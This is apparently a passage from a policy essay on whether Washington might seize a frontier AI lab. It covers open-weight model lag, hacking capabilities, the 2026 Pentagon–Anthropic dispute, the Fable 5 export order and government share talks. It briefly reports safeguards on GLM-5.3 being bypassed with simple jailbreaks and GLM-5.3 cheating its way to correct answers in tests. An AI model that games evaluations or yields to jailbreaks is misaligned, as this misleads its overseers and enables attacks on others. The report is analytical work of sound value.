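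In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin explains this method and uses the trend to make the prediction in the title. On that day, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level a closed model had reached about six months (177 days) earlier. The best closed model available to customers scored 368.

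The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The lag can also change abruptly. A chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A month later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind.

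The gap looks wider in hacking. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Barry puts the resulting lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

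### Why the estimates differ

Raschka and Epoch AI measured different skills in different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public when Epoch AI published its estimate on October 16, but including the model might not have changed the estimate much. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing it. Timing also explains a little of the difference between the two findings. GLM-5.3 had been out for about seven weeks when Epoch AI assessed the gap, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been out for four when Raschka did.

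Open-weight models sometimes lag no further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In May 2026, Epoch AI had found that open models also lagged by four months on average in general ability.

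The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. Either way, the lag was shorter than the six to ten months that the institute had measured through most of 2025.

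The measured lag can depend as much on the benchmark as on the skill being tested. DeepSeek V3 was nearly ten months behind on one index, but SemiAnalysis scored it almost level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 to Fable's 53 on another index from the same testing firm. A single figure for the lag is therefore of little use to a forecaster unless it comes with the name of the test.

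### How long a seized lab would stay ahead

Suppose an agency takes over the lab with the best closed model and stops it from selling to anyone else. Let L be the open-weight lag on the day of the takeover, measured in months of progress at the industry's normal pace, and let r be the lab's speed afterwards, where 1 is its old pace and 0 is a standstill. If open-weight developers carry on as before, the lab's lead after t months is L − (1 − r)t.

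| Lab's pace after the takeover | Lag at the start | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Open models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Unchanged | 7 months | 7 | 7 | Never |
| Half | 3 months | 0 | −3 | After 6 months |
| Half | 7 months | 4 | 1 | After 14 months |
| Standstill | 3 months | −3 | −9 | After 3 months |
| Standstill | 7 months | 1 | −5 | After 7 months |

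If the lab keeps up its old pace, the agency stays ahead indefinitely, although it has each new ability to itself for only three or seven months. So the sceptics' argument works only if a lab would slow down under government control, which jhallard's story of resignations and reluctant staff makes plausible. The argument is then quite strong for a three-month lag, because a lab at half speed would lose its whole lead in six months, about as long as it might take to vet the staff and move them to a secure site.

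Other American companies would probably pass a slow lab before any open model did. On Epoch AI's general index in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found in May equaled 8 points, or about 2 points a month, so Google was roughly six weeks behind. An agency that seized only Anthropic would have no clear lead over OpenAI even on the first day.

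If the leading American labs merged, as Aschenbrenner expects, their remaining competitors would be mainly Chinese, and it would matter less whether those competitors published their weights. Moonshot would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro if it had not published the weights. Publication matters more for criminals, smaller states and others who could not train such a model themselves.

### Whether the true gap is wider

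Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab uses a model internally for two months before selling it, a measured lag of three months is really five. An agency inside the lab would get the private model. But Chinese developers have unpublished models too. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before it released the weights, and had presumably been using it for longer. Nobody outside the companies can make a fair comparison between the two countries, because that would require comparing the private models on both sides.

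Benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. If the lag is ten months, a lab that stopped making progress would keep its lead for ten months, and one that slowed to half speed would keep it for 20. Either would give an agency time to do a lot.

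Practical tests support the same conclusion. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, which closed models did best. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds another warning, based on tests by the security firm Irregular. In June, two other security firms rated GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, but CAISI judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. The British institute thinks its own tests slightly understate the open models' abilities, because it did not try to get the most out of them.

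A country that has a model's weights still needs many chips to use the model widely. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 3,000 gigabytes, so a single copy needs the memory of about 38 Nvidia H100 chips. Running thousands of copies to do research or watch foreign networks would take far more chips, and the United States has many more of them than China.

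That is a reason to doubt that open models give rivals equal power, but it offers little protection against hackers, who may need only one copy. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many. Smaller models that fit on consumer hardware also catch up with the frontier in a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Copying from closed models

Open-weight developers may be keeping up partly by copying. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request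 for comment. The suggestion is unproven. Similarities between the models' answers would not settle it, because the internet is full of text written by American models, and any developer may pick it up.

The worked example assumes that open-weight developers keep their pace whatever happens to the lab. If they rely on distillation, which means training on the answers of the lab's models, losing access to those answers would slow them down. Seizing one lab would make little difference, because they could use another lab's models. Merging all the American labs and ending public sales would cut off their access, and the merged lab's lead could grow rather than shrink. This is one of the better replies that someone on Aschenbrenner's side could make to the sceptics.

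It is uncertain how much the copying contributes. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 analysis, attributes the Kimi K3 model to good work on data, algorithms and training methods, and estimates that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. A company capable of such work would slow down without answers from American models to copy, but it would not stop. Labs can also make copying harder without a government takeover, for example by blocking customers who send suspicious numbers of questions.

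The merged lab would also lose feedback from public users if it cut them off. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead in one technical area, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. A secret project could learn only from its official users.

### Whether open releases will continue

The sceptics' argument would also weaken if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Two companies showed signs of caution in 2026 but still published. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further by reducing its model's hacking skills.

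*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them. Beijing could forbid such releases, and might want to if it thought they helped China's enemies. But a ban would not reverse earlier releases, and Chinese labs would still have the same models. The United States would still have a close competitor, though criminals and small states would have to wait longer for similar models.

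### What a few months are worth

Having a model five months before everyone else can be a large advantage in hacking, because a software flaw is useful only until somebody fixes it. For most other purposes, the head start is a modest advantage.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The paper says this head start ended less than five months later, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Epoch AI's index still put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview in October. The head start may therefore have lasted somewhat longer than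 they think. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills.

A lead of only weeks can matter too. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit that interval. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. With a better model, a defender could have found some of those flaws sooner, and a spy agency could have used them sooner. Spies can also keep the access they gain during a short lead long after the lead ends.

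A short lead therefore has some value, and the sceptics go too far if they say otherwise. But an agency can benefit from one without taking over a lab, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos. It needs early access, and perhaps a delay before others get the model. A takeover would also let the agency decide what the lab trains next, which matters more if it wants a weapon that no company would build for the market.

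The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The British institute measured some of its largest jumps in hacking skill in April 2026, and it warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat them. If AI begins to speed up its own development, as Aschenbrenner expects, systems built three months apart could be very different. A short lag would not deter officials who believed this from taking over frontier AI.

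### Whether diffusion invites control

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that governments should act earlier, while a dangerous ability exists only inside a few companies. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its users can remove the safeguards. Some open models' safeguards have also failed in tests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills, though his company sells a closed alternative.

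Early control of American labs would achieve little against models that China trains independently. It would do more if Chinese developers copy from American models or steal their weights, because delaying a release would then delay the copy. The natural tools against both are better security and a say over releases, which amount to gatekeeping at most. Washington could also forbid Amazon to publish a model like Ergo, but that would probably leave the open-weight market to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models are already better.

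Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the security agencies have accepted that they cannot confine these abilities to well-behaved users. His evidence is a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Agencies that believed they could restrict such models would have had less reason to issue it. However, the US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models only two weeks earlier, so expecting these abilities to spread does not seem to stop officials from trying to control releases. Governments also have little time to act. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, about a week before Moonshot was due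 to publish the weights.

A shorter lag also strengthens one reason for a takeover. A government that thinks three months is too small a lead may try to lengthen it by pooling the labs' chips and researchers. The sceptics assume that officials will decide a short lead isn't worth seizing, but officials could just as easily conclude that the companies are losing the race.

### Foreign users and Chinese models

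Government control could also drive customers away. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's power over releases makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive abroad. A foreign ministry that depends on an American model has to worry that officials will delay or withdraw it. If the ministry has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, it can keep using that model whatever either government decides. The Cairo Review predicts that the dispute over Fable 5 will speed up this shift, but gives no figures on how many users have switched.

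Price is a rival explanation for the popularity of open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who said in July that use of open models had surged because flagship models are "too expensive". On tasks that both models solved reliably in the British institute's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and a comparable Claude model cost $15.17. Price explains less at the very top of the market, where Moonshot charges as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, although that is still half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

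A takeover would presumably frighten foreign customers more than the June restriction did, because it would last longer. An agency that wanted the best hacking tools might accept that. A president who had promised to lead the world in AI would have more to lose, since much of the world could turn to a Chinese model that is three months behind and that users there already have on their own computers.

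## Three tests in 2026: the Pentagon dispute, the Fable 5 order and government shares

Three episodes in 2026 tested how officials weigh such costs. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of those models, and the White House discussed taking shares in the leading labs. None ended in a takeover, but in the first two, officials went further than most sceptics would have guessed.

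### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and trusted the company. The Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the later dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested.

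Anthropic's rules for national security customers were looser than its commercial ones. Agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to. Both bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

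In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" first. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

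Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

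| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei refuses in public |
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| March 3–4 | The Pentagon formally labels Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| Late March | Lin, in San Francisco, blocks the measures challenged in her court while the case proceeds |
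| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel label |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the parallel label by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic even while punishing it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote a four-page memo on March 2 calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, other officials became interested too. Amodei discussed working together on Mythos with senior White House officials on April 17, and around then the NSA and NASA reportedly began to deploy it. Lin's injunction had suspended the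 government-wide ban by then, but it did not require anyone to use Mythos.

### What the courts allowed

Hegseth had used two laws, which is why two courts could reach opposite results. The law Lin considered dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage sensitive military systems. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 had described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition, that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that it had not first given the company a fair chance to respond.

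The government's technical case had also changed during the lawsuit. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or switch off Claude during a military operation. But the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and a week later he wrote only about the risks of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Lin found no evidence that it would. The fear does show that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for new versions of Claude, though it could keep its current copy.

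The appeals court considered a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, whereas Lin thought it had acted in retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

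Party alone does not explain the split among the judges. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, is also a Republican appointee. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when he wrote, and no settlement appears to have followed.

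For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but it can't enforce the wider boycott that Hegseth announced on February 27. The boycott was much more dangerous to Anthropic, which mostly rents its computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so a literal ban on "any commercial activity" would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which can't train models without computers. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott, and the government's lawyers no longer relied on the broadest reading of it.

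These rulings are weak evidence of whether a court would stop a takeover. Both were about excluding a supplier, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another one. No court considered the Defense Production Act, because Hegseth never used it. Anthropic also argued that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, the kind of argument that won the steel seizure case, but Lin held that the company had not shown this. In April the appeals court had weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchasing "during an active military conflict". Judges who defer this much when the government drops a supplier might also defer when it issues a compulsory order in a larger war, although forcing a company to work raises further constitutional objections.

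### Why Hegseth chose exclusion

The Pentagon was asking for the right to use a finished model as it liked, which is a form of access. An order under the Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to sell on those terms but would not by itself have dictated what the company trained next. It could have led to that, because if Claude had kept refusing some military tasks, officials would have had to accept the refusals or order the company to retrain it, as in jhallard's hypothetical dispute.

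It was easier for Hegseth to switch suppliers than to compel Anthropic. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. A reluctant lab is a poor supplier, as jhallard argues, so there was little reason to compel one while a willing competitor was available. Competition would protect labs much less if one lab had a model that nobody else could match, or if all the labs refused the same demand. The government's quick return to Anthropic over Mythos suggests that officials overlook a supplier's politics more readily when its model is hard to replace.

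The dispute also tested whether the industry would defend one of its members. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from four technology trade associations, from employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities, and from 149 former judges. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported the company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* describes the institute's brief as the only one for the government and argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

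The industry's associations objected, with good reason. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves any American company open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. But the objections neither stopped OpenAI from taking the work nor made the Pentagon back down.

Anthropic passed the test of independence used for Boeing because it refused the agency and still trained and sold its next models. The company told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That would be a serious loss, but Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone. A smaller lab, or one that depended on military contracts, might have given in.

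### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had built Mythos 5 for selected organizations and Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with more safeguards, for the public. The dispute began when officials asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

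On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban applied to foreign nationals in the country as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check the citizenship of all its users.

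The administration's stated reason was that hostile users might "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic had thought Fable safe enough to sell and had declined to withdraw it. The two sides agreed more about how the episode ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic called the process collaboration and hoped it would lead to "systematic rules for the whole industry".

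The government relaxed the ban in stages. In the last full week of June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies have Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic made several commitments about future releases:

- It would give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they could look for weaknesses.
- It would set up dedicated research teams to keep its models from conflicting with government priorities.
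- It would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

This was a strong form of gatekeeping because the government withdrew a product that was already on sale. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that made early government access voluntary. Anthropic now promised such access while two of its best models were unavailable, so it made the promise under pressure, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner's quotation marks around "voluntary" imply.

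The episode is not evidence of a takeover by a security agency, though, because the Commerce Department issued the directive. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, and the security agencies would probably have exempted themselves if they had been in charge.

Two details should still worry a sceptic. The first is the ban on foreign employees, which affected the lab's own work as well as its sales. A government that can decide which researchers may work on a model has some control over how the company develops the next one, even if it doesn't tell the company what to build. Officials kept the ban for less than three weeks, too short a time to show how it would affect a research team.

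The new research teams also matter, because a lab that assigns people to problems officials consider important is letting those officials direct a small part of its work. But Anthropic might well have studied jailbreaks anyway, and the published commitments do not let the government choose the company's main research. Public reports do not give the size of the teams or explain who settles disagreements about what counts as a government priority.

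Anthropic's finances also gave the government an advantage. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had recently filed for a stock market listing. Bove thinks open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off the models again, could have hindered the listing. In this case, private capital gave the company a reason to settle quickly, although sceptics usually cite it as a barrier to state control.

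The settlement allowed Anthropic to keep operating. The company was selling a newer model, Fable 5.1, by about the start of September and completed its listing in November.

### Five percent of OpenAI

The talks about government shares were friendlier. Their main precedent is Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants it had already promised, including $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel described the stake as passive. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

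The government did gain some influence through its right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at a fixed $20 a share if Intel stopped owning at least 51 percent of its chip factories. Intel could still sell the factories, but a sale might dilute its other shareholders. A similar term could discourage an AI lab from moving computers abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer, but it would not let the government choose what the lab trains.

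On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part. Trump's reasons were mostly about money and popularity. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that he wanted ordinary Americans to profit from the companies' success and thought this would make them like AI more.

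On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early and reports Sam Altman's argument that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Altman also wanted the other leading companies to contribute 5 percent each.

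At the valuations of late 2026, the gifts would have been large:

- OpenAI: 5% × $1.25 trillion ≈ $63 billion
- Anthropic: 5% × $2.2 trillion = $110 billion

Yet 5 percent of the votes would rarely decide anything, and the shares would go to a public fund rather than the Pentagon. The push for the stake also came largely from the company. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) places the offer in the context of growing scrutiny in Washington of the misuse of advanced models and of who benefits from the industry's valuations. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

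If he is right, a public stake might make a takeover less likely. A government that owned $63 billion of OpenAI would lose money by frightening away the company's customers, and so would the voters who had been promised a share. But the government would also have a reason to rescue OpenAI if the company ran out of cash, and rescues often come with conditions. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. The insurance theory has less support in the case of Anthropic, which stayed out of the June proposal.

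Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that the plans for public ownership had not been carried out by late October, and that some state pension funds were about to profit from AI sooner than those plans would allow, through Anthropic's listing. No government stake in a frontier lab appears to have followed by early December, so the talks had produced none of the four degrees of control.

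### Which predictions did better

| Episode | Who acted | Strongest step taken | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | A security agency and the president | Exclusion from government work and an attempted boycott | Access at most, on terms the company refused to widen |
| Fable 5 directive | The Commerce Department | Withdrawal of two models for 18 days | Gatekeeping |
| Government shares | The White House and OpenAI | Talks | None |

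Tabarrok's view that armies buy general-purpose technology as customers fits the Pentagon dispute well, since the Pentagon quarrelled with one supplier and turned to another. His view does less to explain the threat to compel Anthropic, or the attempt to stop other companies from trading with it, because customers do not usually try to ruin a supplier that refuses their terms.

Events in June weakened the case of sceptics who relied on deregulation or industry influence, since neither kept Anthropic's best products on sale. These sceptics can point out that the restriction ended within three weeks, which is evidence that gatekeeping is hard to sustain, though the government also got commitments in return for lifting it.

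Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, which lends some support to Aschenbrenner because it is close to his worry about chief executives. Officials also turned to a wartime production law, as Aschenbrenner would have expected. But they later dropped it, and neither dispute brought the labs closer to merging. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic drove the leading labs further apart, because OpenAI gained from it.

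Cheng and Katzke's idea of soft nationalization comes closest to describing the year as a whole. Officials tried contract terms, export controls and share ownership within about five months. Cheng and Katzke also expected such controls to accumulate, but a year is too short to tell whether they are building up slowly or just coming and going. Some lasted, including the promise of early access to Anthropic's models, while the courts blocked the boycott, Commerce lifted its ban and the share talks stalled.

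### How much three cases can prove

Three cases can disprove a sweeping claim. The Fable 5 directive alone disproves the claim that the American government could not, or would never, pull a leading model from the market. The cases can also show how officials choose between tools. The record in Lin's court is unusually good evidence of this because it includes emails, memos and an undisputed account of a private meeting.

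The three cases are much weaker evidence of how often such confrontations will end in a takeover. If each had a one-in-four chance of ending in one, there would still be no takeover in three confrontations about 42 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42). Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the cases as independent. The same president was in charge throughout, two of the three cases involved the same company, and bad feeling from the Pentagon dispute may have affected how officials handled Fable 5.

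The timing weakens the evidence further. Aschenbrenner did not expect a government project as early as 2026 either, so the absence of one does little to decide between the two sides. Hegseth's threat is more informative, because a sceptic would have thought it unlikely, but he did not carry it out.

These cases also became public mostly because a company resisted. When a lab agrees to what an agency wants, there may be no lawsuit, ultimatum or news story. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never objected, and outsiders know much less about what those suppliers agreed to. If a security agency does start directing a lab's research, it may well be at a company that agreed to it.

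Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic in personal and political terms, calling it "woke" and arrogant. Another president might have dropped the company quietly or accepted its two bans. A more patient president with better lawyers might instead have got further, by using the Defense Production Act carefully or asking Congress for new powers. Aschenbrenner's forecast and the sceptics' would differ most if a lab had no substitute, every lab refused at once or a war threatened the United States itself, and none of the three cases met any of those conditions.

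## What forecasters and insiders expect

Three disputes are too few to show how likely a takeover is. Some people have tried to estimate the probability, but usable forecasts are scarce. Two researchers surveyed 11 specialists in 2025, and forecasting sites have a handful of relevant questions, each with between four and about a hundred participants. Executives have also made predictions, though most of them stand to gain or lose from the outcome.

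### A workshop with eleven people

The most careful estimate comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025). It draws on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and two large AI companies. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build an AI system by the end of 2035 that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, and estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first such system.

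A project counted as "government-led" only if the government both decided when development started and stopped and received the finished model to use as it saw fit. A president who could halt a company's training run but had no right to the finished model would not meet this definition.

The average answer was 34 percent. Participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian department, would control such a project if there was one. Multiplying the averages gives a rough probability for a project under a security agency:

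- All participants: 34% × 46% ≈ 16%
- Professional forecasters: 28% × 40% ≈ 11%
- Policy experts: 40% × 53% ≈ 21%

That is about a one-in-six chance, over a period that runs seven years past the end of 2028. The figure excludes cases where an agency takes over a lab that then fails to finish first, so the participants may have thought some kind of takeover was slightly more likely.

Few participants expected the government to use coercion. They gave 14 percent to a government-led consortium of labs, 9 percent to a voluntary contract with one company, and 4 percent to a government lab, but only 4 percent to nationalizing a company partway through the work and 3 percent to compelling one by law. Four participants thought officials would prefer a consortium because they would not want to pick a winner. If these forecasts are right, an argument that shows only that Washington won't coerce a lab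 rules out about a fifth of the risk (7 of 34 percentage points).

The participants' reasons for doubt overlap only partly with the sceptics' usual ones. Four expected the government to leave the lead to private companies because of pro-market principles or a lack of expertise. One mentioned the cost of competing with the labs, and none of the listed reasons concerns open-weight models. Four said that AI may advance too fast for a slow government to organize a project in time, a point sceptics make less often. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because the sooner he expects AGI, the less time he leaves the government to organize a project.

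Anderson-Samways and Delaney also gave participants data on 35 past American innovations. Unlike Hanna's history, the data include technologies that the government did not lead, but the share it led depends heavily on which group AI is compared with. The government led 78 percent of megaprojects, 40 percent of general-purpose technologies and 23 percent of past AI developments. The data exclude electricity, Tabarrok's best example, because its development was international. Weighting all five groups of innovations equally gives a 59 percent chance of a government-led project. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but they still ended far below 59 percent.

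The participants were probably right to discount the data, which contain no case of nationalization. The data show how often Washington started or funded a technology, not how often it took over a private industry that was already ahead. The participants were also very unsure. Their 90 percent ranges averaged 11 to 61 percent, and three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. They made these forecasts before Mythos and the disputes of 2026.

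### Forecasting sites and betting markets

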